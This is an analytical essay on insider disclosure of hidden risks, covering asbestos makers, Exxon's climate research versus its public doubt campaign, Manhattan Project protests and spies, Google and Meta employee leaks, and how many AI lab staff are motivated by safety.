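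Workers were exposed throughout the delay. Henry Plooy started work at Johns-Manville's plant in Stockton, California, in 1959, 16 years after Gardner wrote to the company about the mice. He worked there until 1963 and developed mesothelioma. He later sued Metropolitan Life, and the Alameda County Superior Court issued a proposed decision in the case.

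## Exxon's published climate research and its public message

Exxon let its scientists publish, unlike Johns-Manville and the other sponsors of the Saranac Laboratory, who kept the mouse tumours out of print. From the early 1980s, Exxon's scientists wrote papers on how carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would warm the planet, and the company later released a list of more than 50 peer-reviewed articles to show that it had hidden nothing. Yet in the 1990s and 2000s the company told the public, through its chief executives and advertisements, that scientists knew too little to blame fossil fuels for warming. The researchers' papers contradicted this message, but for years none of the researchers seems to have said so in a way that reached the public.

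### A tanker and a modelling group

Two people who worked on Exxon's climate research testified about it under oath at a 2019 U.S. House of Representatives hearing, *Examining the Oil Industry's Efforts to Suppress the Truth About Climate Change*. Edward Garvey, a chemical engineer, joined Exxon soon after college in the late 1970s. Martin Hoffert, a physicist at New York University, was a paid consultant to Exxon from 1981 to 1987. According to the hearing's chairman, Exxon scientist James Black told the company's top executives in 1977 that fossil fuels were releasing enough carbon dioxide to change the climate.

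Exxon started its first large climate project in 1978 under Henry Shaw, a senior scientist. Garvey (2019) recalls in *Written Statement to the Congressional Oversight Committee* that Shaw told him the aim was to earn Exxon a "place at the table" when scientists and policymakers discussed the problem. The company fitted a supertanker, the *Esso Atlantic*, with instruments that measured carbon dioxide in the air and surface water as the ship sailed between the Gulf of Mexico and the Persian Gulf. The measurements were meant to help show how much of the gas the oceans absorb. At its peak the project cost more than $900,000 a year.

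Exxon did not treat this work as a secret. Two geochemists from Columbia University helped design the project and insisted on sharing the findings freely, whereas Saranac's sponsors had owned the data. Exxon also had professional photographers film Garvey on the ship so it could show the project to shareholders. In FRONTLINE's documentary series *The Power of Big Oil* (2022), Garvey reads from a March 1979 presentation that gave, as one reason for the research, Exxon's need for a team "that can credibly carry bad news, if any, to the corporation".

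Around 1980 Exxon also began hiring academics to build computer models of the climate. Hoffert (2019), in *Written Testimony*, says he agreed to help only if the work went to peer-reviewed journals, and that Exxon welcomed the condition. Roger Cohen, who managed the group, told his boss in a memo that the company had an "ethical responsibility" to permit publication. In 1981 he also warned colleagues that warming could "produce effects which will indeed be catastrophic" for a substantial fraction of the population.

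Oil prices fell in 1982 and Exxon began laying off staff. It ended the tanker project so abruptly that Garvey and his colleagues never finished processing their measurements. They had published one paper, describing the equipment, but the Columbia scientists later used the data in several papers of their own. Garvey left in 1983. Inside Climate News' *Former Exxon Scientists Tell Congress of Oil Giant’s Climate Research* quotes him telling the hearing that a "very future-looking energy company" had turned into an oil company.

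Exxon's cuts to its climate research look like ordinary budget cuts. The company also sold its solar and battery research, and if it had been trying to hide bad news about the climate, it probably would not have closed the tanker project and kept the modellers who were forecasting the warming. They continued to publish, and Hoffert counts eight papers with Exxon colleagues, five of them after his contract ended.

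### How good the forecasts were

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), compared ExxonMobil's forecasts with the temperatures later observed. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications for any that projected temperatures over time under a stated carbon dioxide scenario. Twelve documents from 1977 to 2003 qualified, seven internal and five published, and they contained 16 projections. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners, and had taken the other four from outside research.

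For each projection, they compared the forecast rate of warming with the observed rate from the year of publication to 2019, or to the forecast's last year if that came sooner. A projection passed if the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. Ten of the 16 (63%) passed.

A forecaster can understand the climate well and still fail this test by misjudging how much fuel people will burn. A second test allows for that by dividing the warming by the change in radiative forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate system. Scaled to a doubling of carbon dioxide, the result is:

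implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × ΔT ÷ ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. Twelve of the 16 projections (75%) passed this test. Some graphs showed several scenarios. Counting each graph or table once gives 12 sets of projections, of which ten (83%) passed the first test and nine (75%) passed the second. The study's range of 63 to 83% covers both tests and both ways of counting.

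The company's projections were also close, on average, to those of other scientists. This comparison is useful because a projection with wide error bars passes more easily, so the pass rates alone could make vague forecasts look good. The company's projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19 ± 0.03°C for 18 academic and government models. On a skill score where 100% is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than predicting no change, the company's projections averaged 67% and the other 18 averaged 69%.

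Supran and colleagues conclude that Exxon knew as much as academic and government scientists did. Their results also suggest the company knew very little that those scientists didn't. Of the 16 projections, four came from outsiders' peer-reviewed work, seven appeared in papers by company scientists, and four were internal results from a model those company scientists also used in a published paper. Exxon's planning department seems to have produced the remaining projection, from 1982, for itself. Exxon circulated it widely among managers in a briefing marked proprietary.

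### What newspaper readers saw

Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared what the company wrote for different audiences. They collected 187 documents, including 36 *New York Times* advertorials (paid advertisements written like opinion articles). They classed each document as accepting that humans were warming the climate, doubting it, doing both, or taking no position. One of them classed all the documents, and both classed a random sample of 36 documents, agreeing about 90% of the time.

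They also allowed for what scientists knew at the time. They treated doubt about whether the planet was warming as reasonable until 1990, and doubt about whether humans were the cause as reasonable until 1995, the years when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, first reached each conclusion.

Among documents that took a position, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents accepted human-caused warming. Only 12% of the advertorials did, while 81% expressed doubt. In 2020 Supran and Oreskes searched for more advertorials, and the last row of the table uses their larger set.

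| Documents | Examined | Took a position | Of those, accepted human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Other publications, such as reports and speeches | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| *New York Times* advertorials, 1989–2004 | 457 | 39 | 21% |

Journalists and the company had each chosen which internal documents to release, so the 80% is not an estimate of what most people at Exxon thought. The 83% counted as accepting human-caused warming includes papers that merely took it for granted, such as one on storing carbon dioxide by making the ocean more alkaline. An ordinary reader would hardly have taken that paper as a warning.

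The public message was much easier to understand. A 1988 internal memo set out Exxon's strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 1996 Lee Raymond, Exxon's chief executive, told a Detroit business audience that the evidence on human influence was "inconclusive". A year later he said that only 4% of the carbon dioxide entering the atmosphere came from human activities. Hoffert explains that this is misleading because nature absorbs about as much carbon dioxide as it emits. If nature adds 96 units a year and removes 96, the level rises only because of the four units that human activities add.

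Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the climate would differ between 450 and 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide, because "the models simply are not that good". In 1982, Exxon had projected a difference of 1.3°C.

### ExxonMobil's defence

Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil, which says its publications disprove any concealment. It told FRONTLINE that it had never had "any unique or superior knowledge about climate science". James Comer, a Republican congressman, argued at the 2019 hearing that publishing in scientific journals was "an odd way to go about hiding anything". ExxonMobil and Comer are mostly right about the research itself. Sharon Eubanks, a lawyer who testified at the same hearing, said that oil companies had kept their knowledge to themselves, which does not fit Exxon's long list of papers. Supran and Oreskes make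 the more careful claim that the issue is how the company communicated about climate change, not whether it suppressed research.

The company also disputes that it misled anyone. In response to the 2023 study, a spokesman pointed to a 2019 ruling by a New York judge, according to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Accurately Predicted Global Warming, Years Before Casting Doubt on Climate Science*. The judge had cleared ExxonMobil of misleading investors about the risks it faced from climate change, which is a different question from whether its advertisements misled newspaper readers.

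Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, criticised the 2017 study in the journal that had published it. Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered his main objections in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*. Swarup complained that they had examined less than 3% of the companies' advertorials in the *New York Times*. They replied that at most 4% took any position on human-caused warming, and by then they had examined 1,448 advertorials. The share expressing doubt between 1989 and 2004 was 72% in this larger set, compared with 81% in the original one, so their conclusion still holds.

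Swarup also cited a critical review by Kimberly Neuendorf, an academic. Supran and Oreskes object that ExxonMobil paid her to write it for use in lawsuits and that no peer-reviewed journal has published it. These are reasons to read the review sceptically, but they don't show that it is wrong. Supran and Oreskes have interests of their own. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which helped fund the 2017 study, also funds Inside Climate News and groups that support lawsuits against Exxon. Oreskes has been a paid consultant to a law firm that has filed complaints against the company.

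Swarup's complaint that the study conflated Exxon and Mobil matters more for judging the scientists. Until the merger, Mobil ran the advertorials in the 2017 study, while the scientists worked for Exxon. Supran and Oreskes answer that their citations named the company behind each advertorial, that Mobil had known about the risk since at least 1983, and that the merged company inherited responsibility for both companies. That is a fair answer about the company, but an Exxon scientist in 1995 had no special duty to correct Mobil's advertisements. The scientists' silence is harder to excuse when the message came from their own employer, as it did in Raymond's speeches and in every advertorial after the merger.

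### Why the scientists did not contradict the company

Some of them probably thought publishing was enough. Cohen described the company's duty as permitting publication, and Hoffert had joined on the condition that he could publish. Hoffert also hoped that putting Exxon names on climate change papers would make the subject less polarised, and that the results would persuade Exxon to invest in other kinds of energy. Both hopes depended on powerful people reading the papers and changing their minds. The second hope failed even though Cohen passed many of the results up to senior managers. Hoffert grants that his reasons may now seem naive.

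Timing also explains a good deal, because the scientists had no public denial to contradict while most of the work was going on, and the later denial came from people in other parts of the company. When Garvey left in 1983, five years before the memo about emphasising uncertainty, he believed that Exxon was doing the research to be "part of the solution". Hoffert dates the start of the denial campaign to around the time his contract ended in 1987, and he blames the "front office", not the researchers he worked with.

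Garvey had also left Exxon. He went back to Columbia to study estuaries, and he told FRONTLINE that he was "heartbroken" when the company changed course. Someone who left a company years ago may not follow its public statements or feel responsible for them. But Hoffert wrote papers with Exxon scientists into the 1990s, and he was "greatly distressed" that the company was promoting views its own scientists "knew were wrong".

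Hoffert also had less to lose than an employee, since he had a university post and Exxon no longer paid him. According to the Center for Climate Integrity's *The most damning moments from PBS's "The Power of Big Oil"*, he has since called Raymond's 1996 claim "a lie". But he testified to Congress 23 years after Raymond's speech, and his testimony mentions no earlier public protest. Either he did protest earlier and it had little effect, or his strong feelings and independent salary were not enough to make him protest.

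The scientists who stayed at Exxon are harder to judge, because their journal articles don't show whether they objected inside the company. Haroon Kheshgi, one of Hoffert's co-authors there, published projections of warming in 1997 and 2003, while the company was telling the public that such projections were unreliable.

Disagreement among the scientists is the weakest of the four explanations, at least for the 1980s. Hoffert says everyone in the research group accepted that the planet would warm, and Garvey says the only open questions were when and how fast. The documents support both accounts. Supran and colleagues found that company scientists never suggested human-caused warming would not happen, and that the scientists' margins of error were only slightly wider than those of outside academics.

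Later company documents expressed more doubt. A 2002 internal document contained a complaint about the IPCC's "all-too-apparent bias", and a 2003 peer-reviewed paper from the company stated that "our ability to forecast future climate is in question". A scientist who thought the IPCC was overconfident could have seen the advertising as one-sided without thinking it false. Many of the claims were also hard to rebut in a sentence. Oreskes told the hearing that a 1997 Mobil advertisement correctly stated that scientists could not say where particular changes would occur, and that this made the whole advertisement "misleading and yet difficult to refute". An employee who contradicted it in public would have had to argue with their employer about emphasis.

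### What a journal paper does not reach

Mulvey (2017), in *ExxonMobil Attacks New Study That Exposes Its Climate Deception…Again*, quotes Supran and Oreskes's summary that the company contributed "quietly" to climate science and "loudly" to doubts about it. In 1985, for example, Hoffert and Brian Flannery, an Exxon scientist, published a set of projections in a report for the US Department of Energy. The middle projection later received a skill score of 99%, the highest of the 16. Three years after the report, James Hansen of NASA told a Senate hearing that global warming had begun, and the *New York Times* put his testimony on its front page the next day. His projections scored lower, between 38 and 66%, but he had told senators in plain words what his results meant.

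Even specialist reporters could miss the papers. Neela Banerjee, who covered Exxon for Inside Climate News, knew that the company had funded climate denial in the 1990s, but she told FRONTLINE that its rigorous, peer-reviewed research in the 1980s was "staggering" to her. She and other journalists uncovered the story in 2015, 38 years after Black warned the executives, with the help of files that Exxon had given to the University of Texas.

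Exxon's memos showed that managers had read the climate research and that the company planned to emphasise uncertainty anyway. A climate paper can show that carbon dioxide will warm the planet, but not what a company's managers knew or planned, so proving that Exxon's public statements went against its own advice required the memos. An AI lab could end up in the same position if it publishes a bad test result in a system card and its executives then play down the danger. Staff who had fought to get the result published might feel that they had done their part.

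Exxon's scientists completed the first three of the five steps from a finding to public knowledge: they learned of the danger, judged that it mattered and were free to write about it. The fourth step only half succeeded, because the evidence reached other scientists but hardly anyone else. The fifth failed for a long time, and a leak did not fix it. In 1998 someone gave the press a plan that the American Petroleum Institute, Exxon, Chevron and others had helped draw up. Eubanks told the hearing that the plan was to recruit and train scientists to cast doubt on global warming on talk shows and at press briefings, until uncertainty became "part of the conventional wisdom". Two years later, ExxonMobil ran an advertorial in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* that dismissed a federal climate report as based "on unreliable models".

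## Scientists and engineers who protested or leaked, from the Manhattan Project to Facebook

Few of the doctors at Johns-Manville, an asbestos company, or the researchers at Exxon had joined to serve a cause. Organisations that recruited people who believed in a mission may be a better guide to AI labs. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War, is the most extreme example. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first, and some came to see their own work as a danger to the world. More recently, Google and Facebook recruited engineers by promising that they would help organise the world's information or bring people closer together.

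### What the bomb's builders could know

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the army, relied heavily on restricted access. Nobody could travel between sites without his permission, according to the Nuclear Museum in the US. Many workers didn't know they were making a bomb. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed it, was a partial exception. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly talks where senior scientists could discuss problems in each other's work, though not with anyone outside the laboratory.

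Secret information still reached people who weren't supposed to have it. The project's official history counts more than 1,500 such cases, according to *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which veterans of the project founded. Most cases seem to have been accidents. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South gave sermons about the energy in tiny amounts of uranium 235, and investigators traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. An employee who talked too much usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act.

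According to the official history, the main grounds for secrecy were patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers, ahead of the threat of punishment. Here a sense of mission helped keep people quiet, which complicates the expectation that it makes people disclose things. Staff at an AI lab who think they are racing a more reckless rival might feel a similar loyalty.

By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany had no serious bomb programme, which removed the original reason for the race. Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, says in a comment under Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012) that Groves tried to limit the spread of this news so that the scientists would keep working. Norris isn't sure how many of them heard it anyway. If Norris is right, Groves restricted a fact that might have made his staff reconsider their jobs, as well as facts that would have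 helped an enemy.

### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

On June 1, 1945, the Interim Committee, which advised the US government on the bomb, decided that the country should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). The next day the physicist Arthur Compton briefed staff at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory on the committee's findings. A "flurry of activity" followed there, according to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. By June 11, seven scientists led by the physicist James Franck had finished a report.

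Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, called themselves "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of mankind was unaware of. They expected a surprise attack on Japan to set off a nuclear arms race and ruin the chance of an international agreement to prevent one. They argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years because Soviet scientists already understood the basic physics. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island.

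The surviving original is number two of six copies. Its first page has a SECRET stamp and a notice that the Espionage Act forbids showing it to any unauthorised person. A panel of four scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, had the same access to the facts as those who wrote the warning. They considered the proposal and rejected it, replying that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

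Leo Szilard, another member of Franck's committee, had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and helped start the project by drafting a letter for Albert Einstein to sign in 1939. In spring 1945 he gave his arguments against using the bomb to James Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state, who refused to pass them to President Truman. Szilard then wrote *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. The July 17 version had 70 signatures, including his own.

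According to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), secrecy limited who could sign Szilard's petition, since people who didn't know about the bomb could hardly object to its use. The petition spread quickly at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, until military officials stopped it, saying it implied that the project had a usable weapon. Edward Teller meant to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed of having listened.

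Groves had insisted that Szilard's petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves through Groves's deputy. Groves didn't send it to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, until August. Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. In *Szilard Petition, cover letter*, Szilard (1945) had asked colleagues to let everyone in their groups decide whether to sign. The archive's copy of the letter has a declassification stamp from November 1961.

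The signers took a real risk. While Szilard was still collecting names, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser to ask about the adviser's meeting with Szilard. The letter, published as *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*, bore no results he could use. Officials later drew up two lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition and its signers' job titles, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. Few signers worked on weapons after the war, though some stayed away because of moral objections.

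Franck's committee and Szilard wrote only for people who were allowed to know about the bomb. There is no sign that any of the 70 signers tried to give the petition to a newspaper, which would have been a serious crime in wartime and might have helped Japan. The signers also didn't all think using the bomb was wrong, since the petition accepts that the United States might be forced to use it. But because they stayed within official channels, a few officials could stop them without the public hearing that anyone had objected.

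### Rotblat's unexplained departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, resigned from the project on moral grounds. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Rotblat asked to leave late that year, when he learned that Germany had given up on its bomb.

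The head of security at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of being a spy. Rotblat showed that parts of it were invented, and the security head conceded that the file was worthless but still told him not to discuss his reason for leaving with anyone. Rotblat agreed to say he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland, so colleagues who might have shared his doubts thought he was leaving for family reasons. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

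Rotblat later asked colleagues with similar worries why they had stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether the bomb would work and thought the debate about using it could wait until after the test. Some thought it would save American lives, and others feared for their careers. He believed these people were a minority and that most of the scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that people who believe in a mission can keep working after their original reason for joining has gone.

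Rotblat's resignation is the most famous from the Manhattan Project, but the public didn't learn about it until he wrote about it in 1985, 40 years later. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, urges caution about the story. The biographer Andrew Brown argues that the British partly pushed Rotblat out, because a dispute with Groves over foreign scientists gave them a reason to remove anyone who wasn't British. For some years after the war, Rotblat also taught nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic programme. None of this means his objections were insincere.

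### What reached Moscow

Two other physicists at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born communist in the British team, gave Soviet intelligence detailed information on the bomb's design. Theodore Hall approached the Soviets in 1944, when he was 19, and sent the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow. Gusterson (2023) writes that Hall was troubled by reports that Groves had called the Soviet Union the "real" target. If so, he was reacting to much the same remark as Rotblat, who went home. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, is wary of Hall's later explanation that he wanted to preserve a balance of power, and suspects that ego was part of it.

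According to the Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), Fuchs, Hall and a machinist named David Greenglass all spied at Los Alamos without knowing about one another. Their decisions were independent, as Grimes's formula assumes. *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021) reports that historians confirmed a fourth spy there, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019. Most of the project's spies volunteered, more often out of ideology than for money. Groves's security staff read mail and listened to phone calls but caught none of the spies at Los Alamos.

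The Department of Energy estimates that espionage probably gave the Soviet Union the bomb at least 12 to 18 months sooner. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is hard to quantify because Soviet scientists didn't fully trust the stolen information and redid the work themselves. The secrecy itself also alerted a young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov. In April 1942 he warned Stalin about a possible bomb after noticing that American and British papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing.

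Before Hiroshima, some journalists and politicians in Washington also knew that the army was working on an atomic weapon. Most Americans didn't, so the army kept the secret from them much better than from Stalin. An AI lab's research could likewise leak to a rival or a foreign government, which would have good reason to keep quiet about it, while the lab's risk findings stayed hidden from the public.

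### The scientists' campaign of 1945 and 1946

The government revealed the bomb when it destroyed Hiroshima. After that, scientists could talk about the danger without being the ones to reveal the bomb, although they still had to be careful. The Manhattan District, the army's organisation for the project, wrote to remind Szilard that the Espionage Act still applied even though Japan had stopped fighting.

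In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which army lawyers had helped to write. It would have put atomic energy under a commission of soldiers and civilians and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison. *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) describes how scientists at the project's sites compared notes by telegram and telephone and sent representatives to Washington to see senators three times a week. Restricted access had made it hard to circulate one petition, but the army had also gathered hundreds of physicists in a few places, where they got to know one another. By the end of November Truman had dropped his support for the bill. In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement that promised civilian control and the sharing of scientific information.

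The campaigners also wanted the public to know that they had foreseen the danger. In January 1946 Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the Franck Report, asked the army to declassify it. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, compared the original with the version printed that May. Some of the army's cuts concerned thorium, a possible bomb material, but others had no technical content. One deleted passage argued that surprising the world with the bomb could ruin the chance of an agreement. The censors had blacked out another sentence so thoroughly that Wellerstein could not read it until 2014. It apparently expressed a fear that other nations would see the United States as "a nascent Germany". The army used its right to protect military secrets to remove politically embarrassing material as well.

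The scientists then lost part of what they had won. Wellerstein (2013) recounts in *Liminal 1946* that in February Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada to the press, which badly damaged the campaign against secrecy. In April a Senate committee added a strict secrecy clause to McMahon's bill, and the House later raised the maximum penalty to death. The law that Truman signed in August created a civilian commission, but its maximum penalty was far harsher than anything in the bill the scientists had defeated. Civilian control also weakened later, as the military held nearly every American nuclear weapon from the Eisenhower administration onward, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a reference page on the law.

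Another leak that spring revealed that a committee had secretly advised the State Department to put the world's uranium under international control. The department then published the committee's report, and people took it to be official policy even though Truman and some of his advisers disliked it. The leak's effect didn't last either. The American negotiator changed the plan in ways that Oppenheimer thought would wreck it, and the Soviet Union resisted the new terms.

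### Google's drone contract and its Chinese search engine

In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo reported that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone video. The *New York Times* reported in April that more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". The number of signatures later reached about 4,000, and about a dozen people resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

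Employees had been arguing about Maven internally and the public had known about it for weeks, so the letter didn't need to reveal anything. The signers had influence because Google needed them and could not easily replace them. Leaked emails probably helped too, since they suggested that Google expected the military work to grow well beyond what executives had told staff.

Google's staff could not protest in the same way against Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, because hardly any of them knew about it. The Intercept revealed the project in August 2018 from leaked documents and reported that only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 workers had known. About 1,400 employees then signed a letter asking for enough information to make ethical choices about their own work, and Jack Poulson, a research scientist, resigned. In July 2019 a Google vice president told a Senate committee that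 the company had ended the project. Politicians and human rights groups had also criticized it, so the decision can't be credited to staff alone, but none of these critics could have objected without the leak.

Some of these gains did not last. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. In April 2024 Google dismissed 28 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it removed the weapons pledge from its principles. A company that makes a pledge to calm its staff may drop it once it no longer needs to keep them happy.

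### Facebook's research on its own users

Maven and Dragonfly were mainly disputes about what Google should build. Facebook's case is closer to the question about AI labs because its staff had risk findings from the company's own research on how its products affected people.

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. She gave them to the *Wall Street Journal*, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors. One slide about Instagram, which Facebook owns, read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that on most issues in the survey, more of the struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. That is a fair criticism of how people quoted the slide,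 but outsiders could debate the findings only because Haugen had leaked the research.

Facebook paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram less than two weeks after the *Journal*'s story about the slide. In 2023 more than 40 states sued the company, by then called Meta, over harm to young users. The Senate passed a children's online safety bill in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it that year.

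Haugen could copy so much because Facebook let employees read a lot of research outside their own jobs. After the leak, the company made some internal discussion groups private. Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who had studied virtual reality at Meta, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company's lawyers had begun to review and sometimes block research on sensitive subjects after Haugen's disclosures. Sattizahn said a manager had ordered the deletion of an interview in which a German teenager described adults propositioning his younger brother. The two former researchers and some of their colleagues also gave Congress documents.

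Meta called the allegations a false narrative built from a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since 2022. That count doesn't show whether lawyers stopped the most damaging studies. If the researchers are right, Meta responded to a leak partly by limiting what its staff could find out, so that there would be less to leak.

### Protest, disclosure and documents

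| Case | What staff knew | What they did | Did the public learn of it? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report and Szilard's petition, 1945 | The US was about to have atomic bombs and might use them without warning | Appealed to officials in secret | Only after the bombings | Nothing before Hiroshima |
| Rotblat, 1944 | Germany had given up on its bomb | Resigned under a cover story | In 1985 | Nothing at the project |
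| Fuchs and Hall, 1940s | How to build the bomb | Told the Soviet Union | Fuchs in 1950, Hall in the 1990s | Probably an earlier Soviet bomb |
| Scientists' campaign, 1945–46 | The dangers of a weapon that was now public | Lobbied senators and the public | Yes | Civilian control, later weakened, with harsh secrecy rules |
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone video | Signed a letter; some resigned | Already public | Google left and made a weapons pledge, which it dropped in 2025 |
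| Dragonfly, 2018 | Google was building a censored search engine | Leaked documents, then protested | Yes, through the leak | Google ended the project |
| Haugen, 2021 | Facebook's research on harm to users | Gave documents to the press and authorities | Yes | A paused product and pressure on Meta, but also tighter internal access |
| Meta researchers, 2025 | Alleged suppression of child-safety research | Testified and gave Congress documents | Yes | A Senate hearing |

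Protesting against a known project is much easier than revealing a hidden hazard. Thousands of people signed the Maven letter because the dispute was already public and they could sign alongside many others. Haugen and the people who leaked Dragonfly had to take confidential material and risk their careers more or less alone. The 70 signers of Szilard's petition were protesting against a secret project, so they could not appeal to the public without committing a crime. A lab whose staff sign many open letters could therefore still keep a bad test result secret.

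Leaked documents also had effects that employees' opinions did not, but only where the subject was still hidden. The Maven letter and the scientists' lobbying in 1945 worked without revealing a secret because everyone already accepted that the contract and the bomb existed. When outsiders don't know whether a danger is real, a company can dismiss one employee's opinion much more easily than its own slides. This comparison probably overstates the power of documents, because it draws on some of the best-known cases of the past 80 years, and leaks that nobody cared about are less likely to be remembered.

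## How many AI lab staff are motivated by safety, and what that motive does

No lab seems to have published a survey of why its staff took their jobs, so outsiders don't know how many are motivated by safety. The evidence suggests that Anthropic has a lot of such people, OpenAI a fair number, and Google and Meta a smaller share. Even with a good count, we wouldn't know whether they would disclose a hidden risk finding, because someone who fears AI may also fear what happens if their lab falls behind.

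### What the figures measure

The most quoted surveys cover AI researchers in general. The 2022 survey, in which the typical estimate of the risk of extinction was 5%, polled machine learning researchers, so it can't show whether lab staff worry more than their peers elsewhere. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, is running an anonymous survey of employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. It should give a better picture of lab staff, but AIWI doesn't plan to compare the companies, and people who answer a whistleblower group's questions are probably more worried than their colleagues.

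Anthropic has surveyed its engineers and researchers, but the survey was about how AI is changing their work. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes one employee's feeling of "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". That worry is about employment and doesn't show why anyone joined the company.

The best figure covering several labs is a count of signatures on a July 2026 letter asking for ways to slow AI development. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the public list on July 28, when it had 1,134 signatories. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The Week's *Anthropic* puts Anthropic's workforce at about 5,300 after its stock market listing in November, which would mean roughly one employee in ten had signed. The real share was probably somewhat higher, since Anthropic was presumably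 smaller in July and the letter kept gaining signatures. Google's 191 are a tiny part of a company that already had 88,000 workers in 2018, although most of them don't build AI models.

A signature shows that someone supports a policy, but it doesn't show why they took the job. Some signers may have started to worry only after years at a lab, and some worried staff may have chosen not to sign because they thought a slowdown would help China. Signing also took less courage than usual, at least at OpenAI, where the chief scientist signed too. Still, it would be very strange for one in ten employees of an oil or asbestos company to ask for ways to slow down their own industry.

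The size of a lab's safety teams is a poor guide to how many of its staff are motivated by safety. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that collects second-hand figures, lists about 30 safety researchers at OpenAI in 2024, 14 of whom left that year. If that is roughly right, they were a small group in a company with many hundreds of employees. But people in other jobs can also be motivated by safety. Shaya Zarkesh trained Anthropic's models to use computers and later led a team that built tools for its researchers. Neither was a safety job, yet Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, says he joined largely because he believed the company was sincere about the risks. Managers can also change a team's size quickly without changing why anyone joined the company. Anthropic recently moved a substantial number of researchers from improving its models to safety work, and OpenAI dismantled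 its mission alignment team, according to Axios.

Some people have given their reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team until early 2026, wrote that he had moved to San Francisco after his PhD "wanting to contribute to AI safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns*. But he and Zarkesh wrote as they were leaving or after they had left, and people explaining a resignation tend to stress their better motives. Landymore remarks that such letters often promote the person leaving, though Sharma, who hoped to study poetry, had little reason to promote himself.

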